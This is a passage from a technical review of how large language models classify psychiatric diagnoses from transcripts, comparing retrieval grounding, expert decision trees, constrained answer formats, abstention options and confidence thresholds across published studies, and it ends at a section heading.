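When an LLM labels the choir transcript, its prompt may not contain the definition of depression or the rest of the patient's history. Retrieval grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is meant to fill such gaps by fetching relevant documents and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. Expert decision rules instead break a diagnosis into smaller questions and fix in advance which answers lead to which label.

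### How retrieval works and where it fails

The table follows the standard steps as they would apply to the choir transcript.

| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Split | A developer chooses documents, such as a diagnostic manual, and cuts them into passages | A cut separates the list of symptoms from the rule that excludes symptoms caused by a thyroid disorder |
| Index | A program converts each passage into an embedding, or vector | "Low mood" and "no low mood" get similar vectors |
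| Search | The program converts the case into a vector and picks the passages closest to it | The words "tired all the time" bring up passages on chronic fatigue and none on depression |
| Insert | The program adds those passages to the prompt | Irrelevant passages distract the model |
| Answer | The LLM reads the case and the passages and returns a label | The model overlooks the one useful passage or misapplies it |

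The search usually ranks passages by cosine similarity. If q is the vector for the case and d the vector for a passage, then

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. A high value means that two texts resemble each other, and a passage can resemble a case closely without helping to diagnose it. *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, a review, found that most text-based retrieval systems for diagnosis use this basic method.

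Retrieval can add only information that its source contains. A diagnostic manual contains medical knowledge, such as the criteria for depression. With those criteria in the prompt, a model is more likely to detect that the choir transcript supports too few symptoms for a diagnosis. In Bayes' rule, medical knowledge can correct the model's prior and its estimate of how strongly each symptom points to depression. But it can't add missing facts about the patient to the input x, such as how long this patient has been avoiding choir or whether the patient's mood is low.

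A search of the patient's own record might turn up a recent thyroid result or an earlier diagnosis, either of which could change the label, but it can't find the answer to a question that nobody asked. In the clinical comparisons below, the retrieved text came from medical references rather than patients' records, so they test only whether added medical knowledge helps.

### Expert ratings of the retrieved passages

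The most detailed trial is *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, by Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025). They gave 100 questions from real patients and 100 cases in the style of the US medical licensing examination to GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered every question with and without 16 retrieved passages from sources such as research abstracts, clinical guidelines and textbooks. Eighteen medical experts then checked each stage, counting a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported a statement that a correct answer had to contain.

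| | Patients' questions | Examination-style cases |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% |
| Required statements that any passage supported | 40% | 26% |

The search did worse on the examination-style cases, which the researchers attribute to the cases' dense detail about symptoms and medical history. Clinical records are just as dense, so a classifier that uses a whole record as its search query may have similar trouble.

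The models also chose poorly among the passages they received. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones per question, and left about half of the relevant passages unused. Retrieval did not eliminate invented references either. About 38% of Llama's citations pointed to something other than the supplied passages, and the researchers could not verify 77% of those. The figures for GPT-4o were 10% and 13%.

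Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The share of answers without a factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The drop for GPT-4o was only 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on what was factual, so the size of the harm is uncertain. On the full set of examination questions, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4o and from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama.

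Kim and colleagues then trained a filter on the experts' ratings to discard irrelevant passages, and used the model's first answer as a new search query. On MedQA, a set of licensing questions, Llama scored 67.2% without retrieval, 66.0% with 16 unfiltered passages and 76.2% with both changes. GPT-4o gained up to 6.6 points on the two hardest of five tests and nothing on the three where it already scored above 86%. These are the best results from six different numbers of passages, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit.

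Searching with the first answer carries a risk for diagnosis that these tests did not measure. If the model's first guess is "depressed", the second search will mostly return passages about depression, and a thyroid disorder may never be considered.

### Mixed results from other comparisons

Other trials have produced conflicting results on whether retrieval helps. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that Gemini 2.5's accuracy on 488 medical questions rose from 52.2% to 65.6% with retrieval. The researchers warn that they had written the benchmark and could choose documents to suit its questions. Their result is therefore closer to showing what retrieval can do when the search almost always succeeds.

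*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* summarises two smaller studies with opposite results. In one, retrieval eliminated hallucinations when a model answered questions about the contrast agents used in radiology. In the other, on antibiotics for preventing heart infection, retrieval lowered the accuracy of two models and left a third model's accuracy about the same.

In psychiatry, the review *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health* notes that retrieving diagnostic criteria helped in some cases but sometimes added noise or reduced performance. Lenz and colleagues found similarly mixed effects on symptom ratings when they put definitions directly into the prompt, without a search.

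Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders*, built a more elaborate system around DSM-5-TR, the 2022 revision of the American diagnostic manual. GPT-3.5 extracts the symptoms from a case, and a search finds 10 to 30 similar entries in a database of diagnostic criteria. GPT-3.5 then checks the entries for negations and exclusions, which keeps "no low mood" from being treated as low mood. The system uses the remaining entries to produce a ranked list of disorders.

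On 35 examination questions, ChatGPT-4o without access to the database included the correct diagnosis in its top five and top ten significantly more often than CapyEngine. But a classifier returns only one label, and the accuracy of the two systems' first diagnoses did not differ significantly. ChatGPT-4o's accuracy fell by 69 percentage points between its top ten and its first choice, so its first choice was right at most 31% of the time. It was prompted for the "top ten potential diagnoses" but not explicitly told to list the most likely first, which may explain part of the fall. The comparison can't isolate the effect of retrieval because CapyEngine ran on a much older model.

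### Relevant passages that do not settle the question

A passage can be relevant without containing the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it, and insufficient if the necessary information is missing, incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a later summary by two of the researchers, gives the example of a question asking which laboratory housed the room that gave the "404" web error its name. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is relevant but insufficient, while a passage naming a room at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is sufficient. The story about the room is a myth, so a text can meet the definition and still give a false answer. The rater judges only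 whether the text supports an answer, but this also lets a program apply the test to a new case whose true answer nobody knows yet.

People first labelled the context in 115 question-context pairs as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question, without using the correct answers or the models' responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93% of their labels. The table shows how four models from 2024 answered the same questions. Answers not included in the table were correct.

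| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

All four models abstained far more often on questions with insufficient context, so they detected many of the gaps. But three still answered more than a third of those questions incorrectly.

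Joren and colleagues also found that retrieval made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is desirable, because many of the retrieved passages supplied the answer. Gemini's 100% comes from a test that includes questions whose answers change over time, and abstaining on those without a source is sensible.

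The rise in wrong answers is more worrying. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The second figure covers only questions for which the search failed, which may be harder than average, so the passages may not have caused the whole increase. But the researchers suspect that added text makes a model more confident even when the text lacks the answer.

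On the larger tests, models also answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from knowledge acquired in training. Others were lucky guesses, which are especially likely when there are only two possible answers, as with a depression classifier.

Models can still answer correctly when the context is insufficient, so Joren and colleagues didn't make them abstain in every such case. They combined the sufficiency rating with the model's stated confidence to predict which answers would be wrong. At the same rate of answering, this raised the share of correct answers by up to about 10% compared with using confidence alone. Retraining a small model, Mistral 7B, was less successful. After it trained on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know", its abstention rate on one test fell from 11.8% to about 2%.

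A diagnostic classifier would need to check whether the retrieved text and the patient's facts together are enough to decide whether a diagnosis applies. All nine criteria for depression are relevant to the choir transcript, but the criteria and the transcript together don't establish whether the patient meets them. The 93% agreement was measured on short factual questions and can't be assumed to hold for long clinical records without testing.

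### Retrieval and demographic bias

Retrieval might reduce bias by replacing stereotypes with evidence. *Retrieval-augmented generation for generative artificial intelligence in health care* proposes fetching research on how diseases present in particular groups, such as women or an ethnic minority. But retrieval could also worsen bias if the patient's identity changes which passages the search returns.

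Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, changed the race and gender in medical questions and compared the passages retrieved. The sets of passages for different versions of a question overlapped by 61–76%. Some of the differences may be clinically appropriate, and harmless rewording could account for others.

Their accuracy results are harder to use. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model, was 13 percentage points more accurate on one test for the best-served group than for the worst-served group. Its average accuracy on this test was 18.7%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Taking the most common answer across all versions of a question reduced the gap to 7 points but raised accuracy to only 22.9%. This kind of vote also discards the patient's sex when it is clinically relevant.

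Studies outside medicine point in both directions:

- *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that 28.5% of changes to demographic wording altered the retrieved text enough to count as a fairness violation. Race had the largest effect and age the smallest.
- In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), retrieving from a collection of stereotyped documents raised GPT-3.5's bias score on ambiguous questions about nationality from 17.8 to 24.1, even though the documents did not cover nationality.
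- *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) found that standard retrieval generally reduced bias, across more than 13 types. Its subtitle adds that "reasoning hurts".

The contents of the collection probably explain much of the disagreement. None of these studies compared diagnoses for otherwise identical patients with and without retrieval, so they don't show whether retrieval would reduce the large shifts that McCalla and colleagues found in ambiguous eating-disorder cases.

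### Diagnosis by yes-or-no questions

Retrieved criteria leave the model to decide how to apply them. A decision tree removes much of that freedom. A simplified tree for depression might ask:

1. Has the patient had low mood or lost interest in most activities, nearly every day for two weeks? If not, leave this branch.
2. Were at least five of the nine symptoms present in those two weeks? If not, consider milder conditions.
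3. Does a drug, medicine or physical illness explain the symptoms? If so, consider that cause instead.
4. Has the patient ever had a manic episode? If so, consider bipolar disorder.

The LLM answers each question based on the case, and its answers determine the path to a label. A psychiatrist can inspect every step and find the answer that led to a wrong label.

Sarma, Hanss and colleagues tested this approach in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (January 2026). They adapted decision trees from a handbook that accompanies DSM-5-TR and took cases from a companion book of clinical vignettes. They used 93 vignettes, according to *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the study. Some vignettes were used to refine the trees' questions, and the rest to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4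 and GPT-4o. Each model either named the diagnoses directly or answered the trees' questions.

The models misread some of the experts' terms. For instance, they confused substance use with the side effects of medicines and misinterpreted "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts that a person finds alien or unwanted. The researchers therefore rewrote the questions until the models interpreted them correctly.

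| GPT-4o | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 76.7% | 40.4% |
| Decision trees | 70.9% | 65.3% |

These percentages imply that the trees greatly reduced overdiagnosis. For every 100 diagnoses the vignettes were written to depict, the direct prompt found about 77 and added roughly 113 wrong ones, while the trees found about 71 and added roughly 38. The trees therefore produced about 75 fewer wrong diagnoses but missed six more correct ones, and the F1 score rose from about 0.53 to 0.68.

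Decision trees increased PPV in all six experiments and F1 in five. The drop in GPT-4o's sensitivity shown in the table was not statistically significant, but sensitivity fell significantly in four of the six experiments. The additional missed diagnoses could be acceptable for a mild phobia but serious for a psychotic illness.

### Questions that the case does not answer

A decision tree can direct a case correctly only if the case contains the answers to its questions. The choir transcript doesn't contain enough information to answer the first question, because the patient never mentions mood and has stopped only one activity. If the model must answer yes or no, it has to guess. It will then either stop checking for depression after a "no" or base every later step on an unsupported "yes".

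Each additional guess also makes an error more likely. Suppose a transcript doesn't answer three questions on the correct path, and the model guesses each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will follow that path to the end only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time, but its label will look as definite as one based on a complete interview.

Allowing "not stated" as a third answer would help. The program could then follow both branches and return a label only if they led to the same one, the same logic that settled some of the incomplete stroke scores discussed earlier. If the branches led to different labels, the unanswered question would be the one to ask the patient. The models tested by Watanabe and colleagues often assumed a plausible value for a missing fact, so a model might still fail to use the third answer.

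The system could also conduct the assessment itself. Wu, Wan and colleagues (2025) built WiseMind, which combines one LLM agent for diagnostic logic with another for empathetic communication. Unlike a decision tree applied to a finished transcript, a system that converses with patients can ask about their mood.

### Reasoning models and pairwise elimination

In June 2026, the same group published a second study, *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues). It used 106 vignettes from the same book to test two other ways to reduce overdiagnosis. One was to use a reasoning model, and the other was to have the model check its list of diagnoses by comparing them in pairs. For each pair, the model was asked in a new prompt whether the patient needed both diagnoses or whether one explained the symptoms better.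 The program then deleted any diagnosis that the model rejected.

| Model | Reasons first | PPV, direct | PPV, after elimination | Sensitivity, direct | Sensitivity, after elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| o3-pro | Yes | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

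Both methods significantly raised PPV, but neither significantly changed sensitivity. The highest PPV, 0.78, came from o3-pro with elimination, a result the paper describes as the best overall performance.

The counts of individual diagnoses suggest a different choice. Elimination worked well for Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing 54 wrong diagnoses and only 3 correct ones from its lists. It removed 8 wrong diagnoses and 9 correct ones from o3-pro's lists. o3-pro's PPV still rose, because wrong diagnoses made up a larger share of the deletions than of the original list. But its F1 score calculated from the totals fell from 0.78 to 0.77, so the extra step achieved little for o3-pro.

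The elimination prompt may explain some of the lost diagnoses. As printed in the paper, it names the two disorders but does not include the vignette, and the researchers state that each prompt ran without any earlier input. If the vignette was absent, the model could not check either diagnosis against the patient's symptoms and could only judge which disorders tend to explain each other. That would remove common redundancies, but also some correct diagnoses in patients who had both disorders.

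The direct results suggest that newer models overdiagnose less. o3-pro had a higher PPV without any rules (0.76) than GPT-4o had with decision trees (0.65). The two studies used different selections of vignettes, so the gap is only approximate. The June study did not test trees, so it does not show whether they would still help a strong reasoning model.

### The patient with no disorder

One of the 106 vignettes describes a person to whom no diagnosis applies. All four models diagnosed this person with at least one disorder, both with and without elimination.

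The method made this failure very likely. The direct prompt described the case as a patient "with one or more psychiatric DSM-5-TR diagnoses", which was false for this person. Elimination could not correct the wrong diagnosis, because it needs two diagnoses to compare and stops when one remains. A fair test would use a prompt which states that some people have no disorder, and would let the model return an empty list. It would also need many more healthy people, since a single case can't show how often a model would diagnose a disorder in someone healthy.

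### Why teaching cases flatter every method

PPV is also higher here than it would be in screening, because the vignettes include too few healthy people. With elimination, o3-pro made about 119 correct and 38 wrong diagnoses per 100 vignettes, a PPV of 76% calculated from the totals. If a clinic screened 100 such patients and 900 people with no disorder, and the model gave one in ten of the healthy people a wrong diagnosis, the 90 additional wrong diagnoses would reduce PPV to 119 / (119 + 38 + 90) ≈ 48%.

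Teaching vignettes are also unusually complete. Their writers know the diagnosis and want students to reach it, so they tend to include the duration of the symptoms, the relevant history and the findings that rule out alternatives. This helps a decision tree, because most of its questions have answers in the text, and it also helps direct prompting, because the case resembles the textbook description of the disorder.

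The scoring in the June study was also generous. Sarma and colleagues removed details such as severity from the diagnoses before comparing them, and merged the various forms of dementia and milder cognitive decline into one category. The models might also have seen the book in training. When the researchers gave them the start of each vignette and asked for the next sentences, no model reproduced one exactly, which makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

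These advantages apply to every method, so comparisons between methods on the same vignettes are more trustworthy than the scores. But even the ranking could change on real records, because a decision tree depends on specific facts that a short transcript often lacks. Sarma told Dolan that diagnosing vignettes is much easier than diagnosing patients, and expected the models to do much worse in the real world.

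## Trials of fixed answer formats, abstention options and confidence thresholds

When a transcript lacks the facts needed for a diagnosis, the right answer is that the diagnosis cannot be determined yet. A classifier can give that answer only if its developer includes it among the permitted labels or sets doubtful cases aside.

### How software enforces a list of labels

A prompt can ask for one of two labels, but the model may still write something else. Developers can prevent this with constrained decoding, in which software steps in each time the model is about to produce a token. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, which is called masking, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. If p(v) is the model's original probability for a permitted token v, the new probability is

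q(v) = p(v) / Z

where Z is the total probability that all the permitted tokens had before masking.

Suppose a model reads the choir transcript and each possible answer is a single token. The developer then removes "cannot tell" from the list.

| Answer | Original probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell | 0.60 | 0 |
| Depressed | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 |
| Not depressed | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 |

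The model's uncertain output has become a positive label, and a program that stores the new probability would also record 62.5% confidence in an answer that originally had 25%.

Masking guarantees a valid label, but the evidence may not support that label. *LLM StructCore* (2026), in which a model reads clinical notes and fills in a 134-item form about breathlessness, distinguishes outputs with an invalid structure from entries that the notes do not support. Ordinary code can make every form structurally valid, but it would not catch an invented symptom entered in the correct box.

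Masking can also distort the choice between labels of several tokens, because the software masks one token at a time. Suppose the permitted labels are "major depression" and "no disorder". Without masking, the model would write "major stress" with a probability of 0.50, "major depression" with 0.10, "no disorder" with 0.30 and something else with 0.10. Of the two permitted labels, "no disorder" is three times as likely. But the software first compares "major" (0.60) with "no" (0.30), so "major" gets a probability of 0.67. The only permitted continuation is then "depression", so "major depression" also gets 0.67. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) makes the general point that masking each step differs from choosing among complete valid answers according to their original probabilities.

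*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the correct answer is on the list. The proof holds the prompt, the expected format and the model's prior reasoning fixed. Masking divides the probability of the correct answer by a number no greater than 1, so it stays the same or rises. In the example with three answers, the probability of "not depressed" rises from 0.15 to 0.375, which helps if that answer is correct. If "cannot tell" is correct, its probability falls from 0.60 to zero. If a developer removes the abstention option, the proof therefore no longer covers the cases where the evidence is missing.

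### Whether a fixed format lowers accuracy

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that LLMs reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a structured format such as JSON, which stores information in named fields. Researchers have since tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking tokens that would break it.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. For the six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by 1.6 points. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no average loss in accuracy when asked for a format without masking. However, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59.4 points on mathematics when software enforced XML, another structured format, but gained 2.2 points with JSON.

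*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite, attributing lost accuracy more to masking than to the request for JSON. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while masking lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Nguyen and colleagues found that open models were at least as accurate with masking as without it when prompts and formats were identical. Their proof concerns only the final answer, so it does not rule out a loss of accuracy when the reasoning is masked as well. This may explain some of the disagreement, along with differences in models and software.

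The amount of formatting also affects accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 56% of hard mathematics problems when it reasoned freely, 51% when it had to return valid JSON and 40% when the prompt described a detailed structure. In *The Format Tax*, letting the model reason first and then convert its conclusion into a label recovered most of the lost accuracy. But if the model concludes that the transcript does not settle the question, a second step with only two labels will discard that conclusion.

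None of these tests involved patients. *Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 100 radiology request forms that a radiologist had written to resemble real ones. For each form, the models chose the type of scan, body region, contrast and urgency. The table gives the share of forms for which all four choices were correct.

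| Model | Free text | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 76% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 41% |
| MedGemma 27B | 31% | 34% |

GPT-5-Thinking got worse at choosing the body region and contrast, but not the urgency. The researchers used it through a web interface and describe masking only for the open models, so the decline probably came from the instructions. They highlight Gemini's improvement, but it doesn't meet their own criterion for a relevant difference because the confidence intervals overlap (43.3–62.5% and 56.3–74.5%).

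The radiologists also judged every free-text answer, whereas software checked the fixed answers first and the radiologists reviewed only the mismatches. This difference could have shifted the scores, but it does not easily explain why two models' scores moved in opposite directions. A hospital would need to test its own model in the format it plans to use.

### Advice that does not fit the options

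A short list of options can be too limited for triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. An earlier study reported that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The study's prompt required ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters and banned follow-up questions.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models an asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats, forced letter choice and free text. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time in free text. The other two models, both Claude, were right every time in both formats.

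A broader test found the opposite. The researchers rewrote 60 of the earlier study's cases as patients' messages and gave them to six models. The models were right 84.4% of the time when they had to answer with a letter and 78.7% of the time when they answered in free text. In the four clearest emergencies, they recommended care that was not urgent enough in 21% of letter answers and 50% of free-text answers.

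All of those free-text errors were recommendations to get care the same day. The scale offered only "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", so the LLM judges that converted the text to letters had to pick one of them. In 60% of the free-text answers, the urgency also depended on something the patient had to check or report, a condition that a letter cannot express.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked inside smaller open models for the source of the format effect. Gemma 3 4B was right in 55.0% of cases when it answered with letters and 71.7% when it answered in free text, whereas Gemma 3 12B was more accurate with letters (81.7%) than in free text (71.7%). Reassigning the letters to different options raised the 4B model's accuracy to 69.8%, so most of its loss in the letter format depended on which letter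 was originally assigned to each option.

The researchers could distinguish emergencies from other cases using the models' internal activity as the models read each case, almost equally well in both formats. This signal was weaker when the models chose a letter, and in Qwen3-8B it fell to chance. The information may therefore have been present during reading but had little influence on the answer. The experiment did not establish this, because models do not necessarily use every signal that researchers can detect.

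The answer format for the choir transcript would be better with a "cannot tell" option and a field for the missing fact, such as whether the patient's mood has been low. Software must also act on the abstention. In Vohra's experiment, Claude's output often contained a disease in the diagnosis field and a statement elsewhere that it had no image.

### What models do with an abstention option

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests of abstention, with more than 2.6 million answers from 17 LLMs. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open models from four families, which ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters.

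The questions came from three collections. MedMCQA contains questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, MedQA contains cases in the style of the US licensing examination, and JAMA Clinical Challenges contains descriptions of complex real patients with questions about what the doctor should do next. The open models answered 1,200 questions from each collection, and the OpenAI models answered 400.

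The researchers first presented each question with its correct answer and one to four wrong ones. They then replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", so choosing the replacement was the only way to avoid a wrong answer. The table gives the results with three wrong options.

| Questions | Average model: correct answer present | Average model: chose "None of the Above" | GPT-5.2: correct answer present | GPT-5.2: chose "None of the Above" |
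|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 59.3% | 32.1% | 84.0% | 51.5% |
| MedQA | 62.0% | 38.4% | 92.2% | 74.0% |
| JAMA | 52.5% | 26.0% | 78.5% | 50.7% |

On the JAMA cases, the average model chose "None of the Above" barely more often than it would have by picking randomly among four options. GPT-5.2 did better, but still gave a wrong answer about half the time. Adding wrong options made abstention less likely. GPT-5.2 abstained on 83.8% of the JAMA cases with one wrong option, 63.0% with two and 50.7% with three. A patient whose disease is missing from a classifier's list may therefore be more likely to get a wrong label if the list is long.

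The wording of the option also mattered. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time, compared with about half for "None of the Above". The three options differ in meaning, although Guo and colleagues treat them as having the same function because each avoids a wrong answer. If a model identifies the correct treatment and finds that it is not listed, "None of the Above" is accurate but "I don't know" is false. Part of the drop may therefore be reasonable, although it is not reasonable to choose a wrong treatment instead.

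The researchers call the gap between accuracy and abstention the "humility deficit":

humility deficit = accuracy when the correct answer is present − abstention rate when it is absent

On the JAMA cases with three wrong options, the deficit grew from 23 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 39 points for the largest. Guo and colleagues conclude that it worsens as models get larger. GPT-5.2 does not fit this pattern well, because its deficit was 28 points and the older GPT-4o's was 39. (The paper's discussion describes GPT-5.2 as having the lowest abstention rate of any model, but its results list the highest rate of all for GPT-5.2 on these cases.)

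The deficit is also an awkward measure of caution. Llama 3.2 1B had a deficit of almost zero because it was right 24.4% of the time and abstained 24.0% of the time, both close to the rates expected from random selection. If a model becomes more accurate but abstains as often as before, its deficit grows.

In another experiment, the researchers told the models to choose "None of the Above" if they could rule out every listed answer and "I don't know" if they were unsure. On the JAMA cases, the models, on average, chose "I don't know" 5% of the time and a wrong answer 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases in every collection.

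An "I don't know" option should draw uncertain answers away from the other options, but it did so for only 4 of the 17 models on the JAMA cases. Some models chose "None of the Above" more often, while others gave more wrong answers. GPT-5.2's wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. When it reasoned step by step, they fell by 6 points on the JAMA cases and rose by 7 on MedQA. The effect depended on the model, the questions and the prompt, although the paper's summary states that including "I don't know" increases wrong selections. With 400 questions, a 3-point change is only 12 answers.

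Like the test by Handler and colleagues, *CLEAR* removed the correct option from exam-style questions but left the patient's facts in place, so it does not show how often a depression classifier would abstain on an incomplete transcript. Exam questions normally include a correct option, so models trained on them may have learned to answer as if one is always there. Models behave differently when a task makes missing information explicit. GPT-5.1, for instance, overused "not assessable" when it rated psychiatric symptoms. Developers need to measure how their own model uses an abstention option, since adding one may change little or even increase errors.

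### Setting a confidence threshold

A developer can withhold labels whose confidence scores fall below a cut-off, as in Chow's rule, instead of relying on the model to abstain. A person then has to assess the withheld cases. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 transcripts and gets 155 wrong, with the errors concentrated among the lower scores.

| Cut-off | Labels returned | Wrong labels | Error rate among returned labels | Cases withheld |
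|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 155 | 15.5% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 900 | 115 | 12.8% | 100 |
| 0.8 | 700 | 65 | 9.3% | 300 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 600 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 removes 45 errors but withholds 255 correct labels. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is and whether the clinic has enough staff to assess another 300 people. Prompting models to be cautious has a similar trade-off, as some models in *ClinDet-Bench* then answered fewer of the cases they could have settled.

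The method depends on a score that is lower for wrong labels than for correct ones. A program can obtain such a score in several ways.

| Method | What the program does | Possible result for the choir transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Asks the model how sure it is | "Depressed, 80% sure" |
| Token probability | Reads the probability that the model gave to the label | 0.625 for "depressed" |
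| Agreement across runs | Repeats the prompt and counts the labels | "Depressed" in 7 of 10 runs |
| Conformal prediction | Uses labelled patients to convert a score into a set of plausible labels | Both "depressed" and "not depressed" |

### Stated confidence in psychiatric triage

A model's stated confidence is the easiest score to collect, but it can be nearly useless. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) gave each chatbot 112 invented cases and asked for one of four urgency levels, a reason and a confidence rating. The chatbots included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

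The chatbots chose the intended level only 53% of the time, yet 95.6% of their confidence ratings were "high". In 763 of their 786 errors, they recommended care that was too urgent. They missed 23 of 415 emergencies and rated their confidence as "high" in all 23. A rule that accepted only high-confidence answers would therefore have caught none of these 23 errors.

These messages contained all the facts needed for triage, so missing information does not explain why the ratings failed. Clinicians who rated the same cases agreed in only 63% of pairwise comparisons, which suggests that high confidence was unwarranted in many of the cases.

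Maximin Lange of King's College London reports in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that models also gave recommendations for patients unlike those they had trained on with the same numerical confidence as for textbook cases. Lange and colleagues designed a framework called BODHI to make models express doubt and ask for context. In tests on written cases, it raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. Asking for missing information is often more useful than lowering a confidence score, but a classifier that receives a finished transcript can't get an answer.

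### Token probabilities and label wording

Token probabilities come directly from the model's calculation, so they vary more finely than words such as "high". But they measure how likely the label's text is, which depends on its wording as well as on the patient. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) explains that a long label tends to get a low probability because the probabilities of its tokens are multiplied together. A label whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.36, so it ranks below a single-token label with 0.40.

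Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities corrects for length and raises the three-token label's score to 0.36^(1/3) ≈ 0.71. But this can favour stock phrases, whose later words are easy to predict from the earlier ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore also divide each label's score by the score it gets when the input is empty or meaningless, such as "N/A". With five labelled examples in the prompt, their method improved the F1 score by 6.9 to 8.8 points over the next best method, averaged over eight non-medical datasets. It made results worse on two datasets with few, simple labels.

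Their correction treats all labels as equally likely when there is no evidence, whereas a clinic should start from its base rate. Suppose a model gives "depressed" a probability of 0.60 for an empty transcript and 0.70 for a real one. The odds rise from 1.5 to 2.33, a factor of about 1.56. At a base rate of 10%, the starting odds are 1/9, and multiplying them by 1.56 gives a probability of about 15%. This calculation works only if the change in the model's odds reflects the strength of the evidence, which the clinic would have to check against patients with known diagnoses.

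Label probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. If it has just written "the patient therefore has depression", the label "depressed" is almost certain to follow. The label's probability then measures how well it fits the model's own text, even if the reasoning started from a guess.

### Conditional perplexity in published case reports

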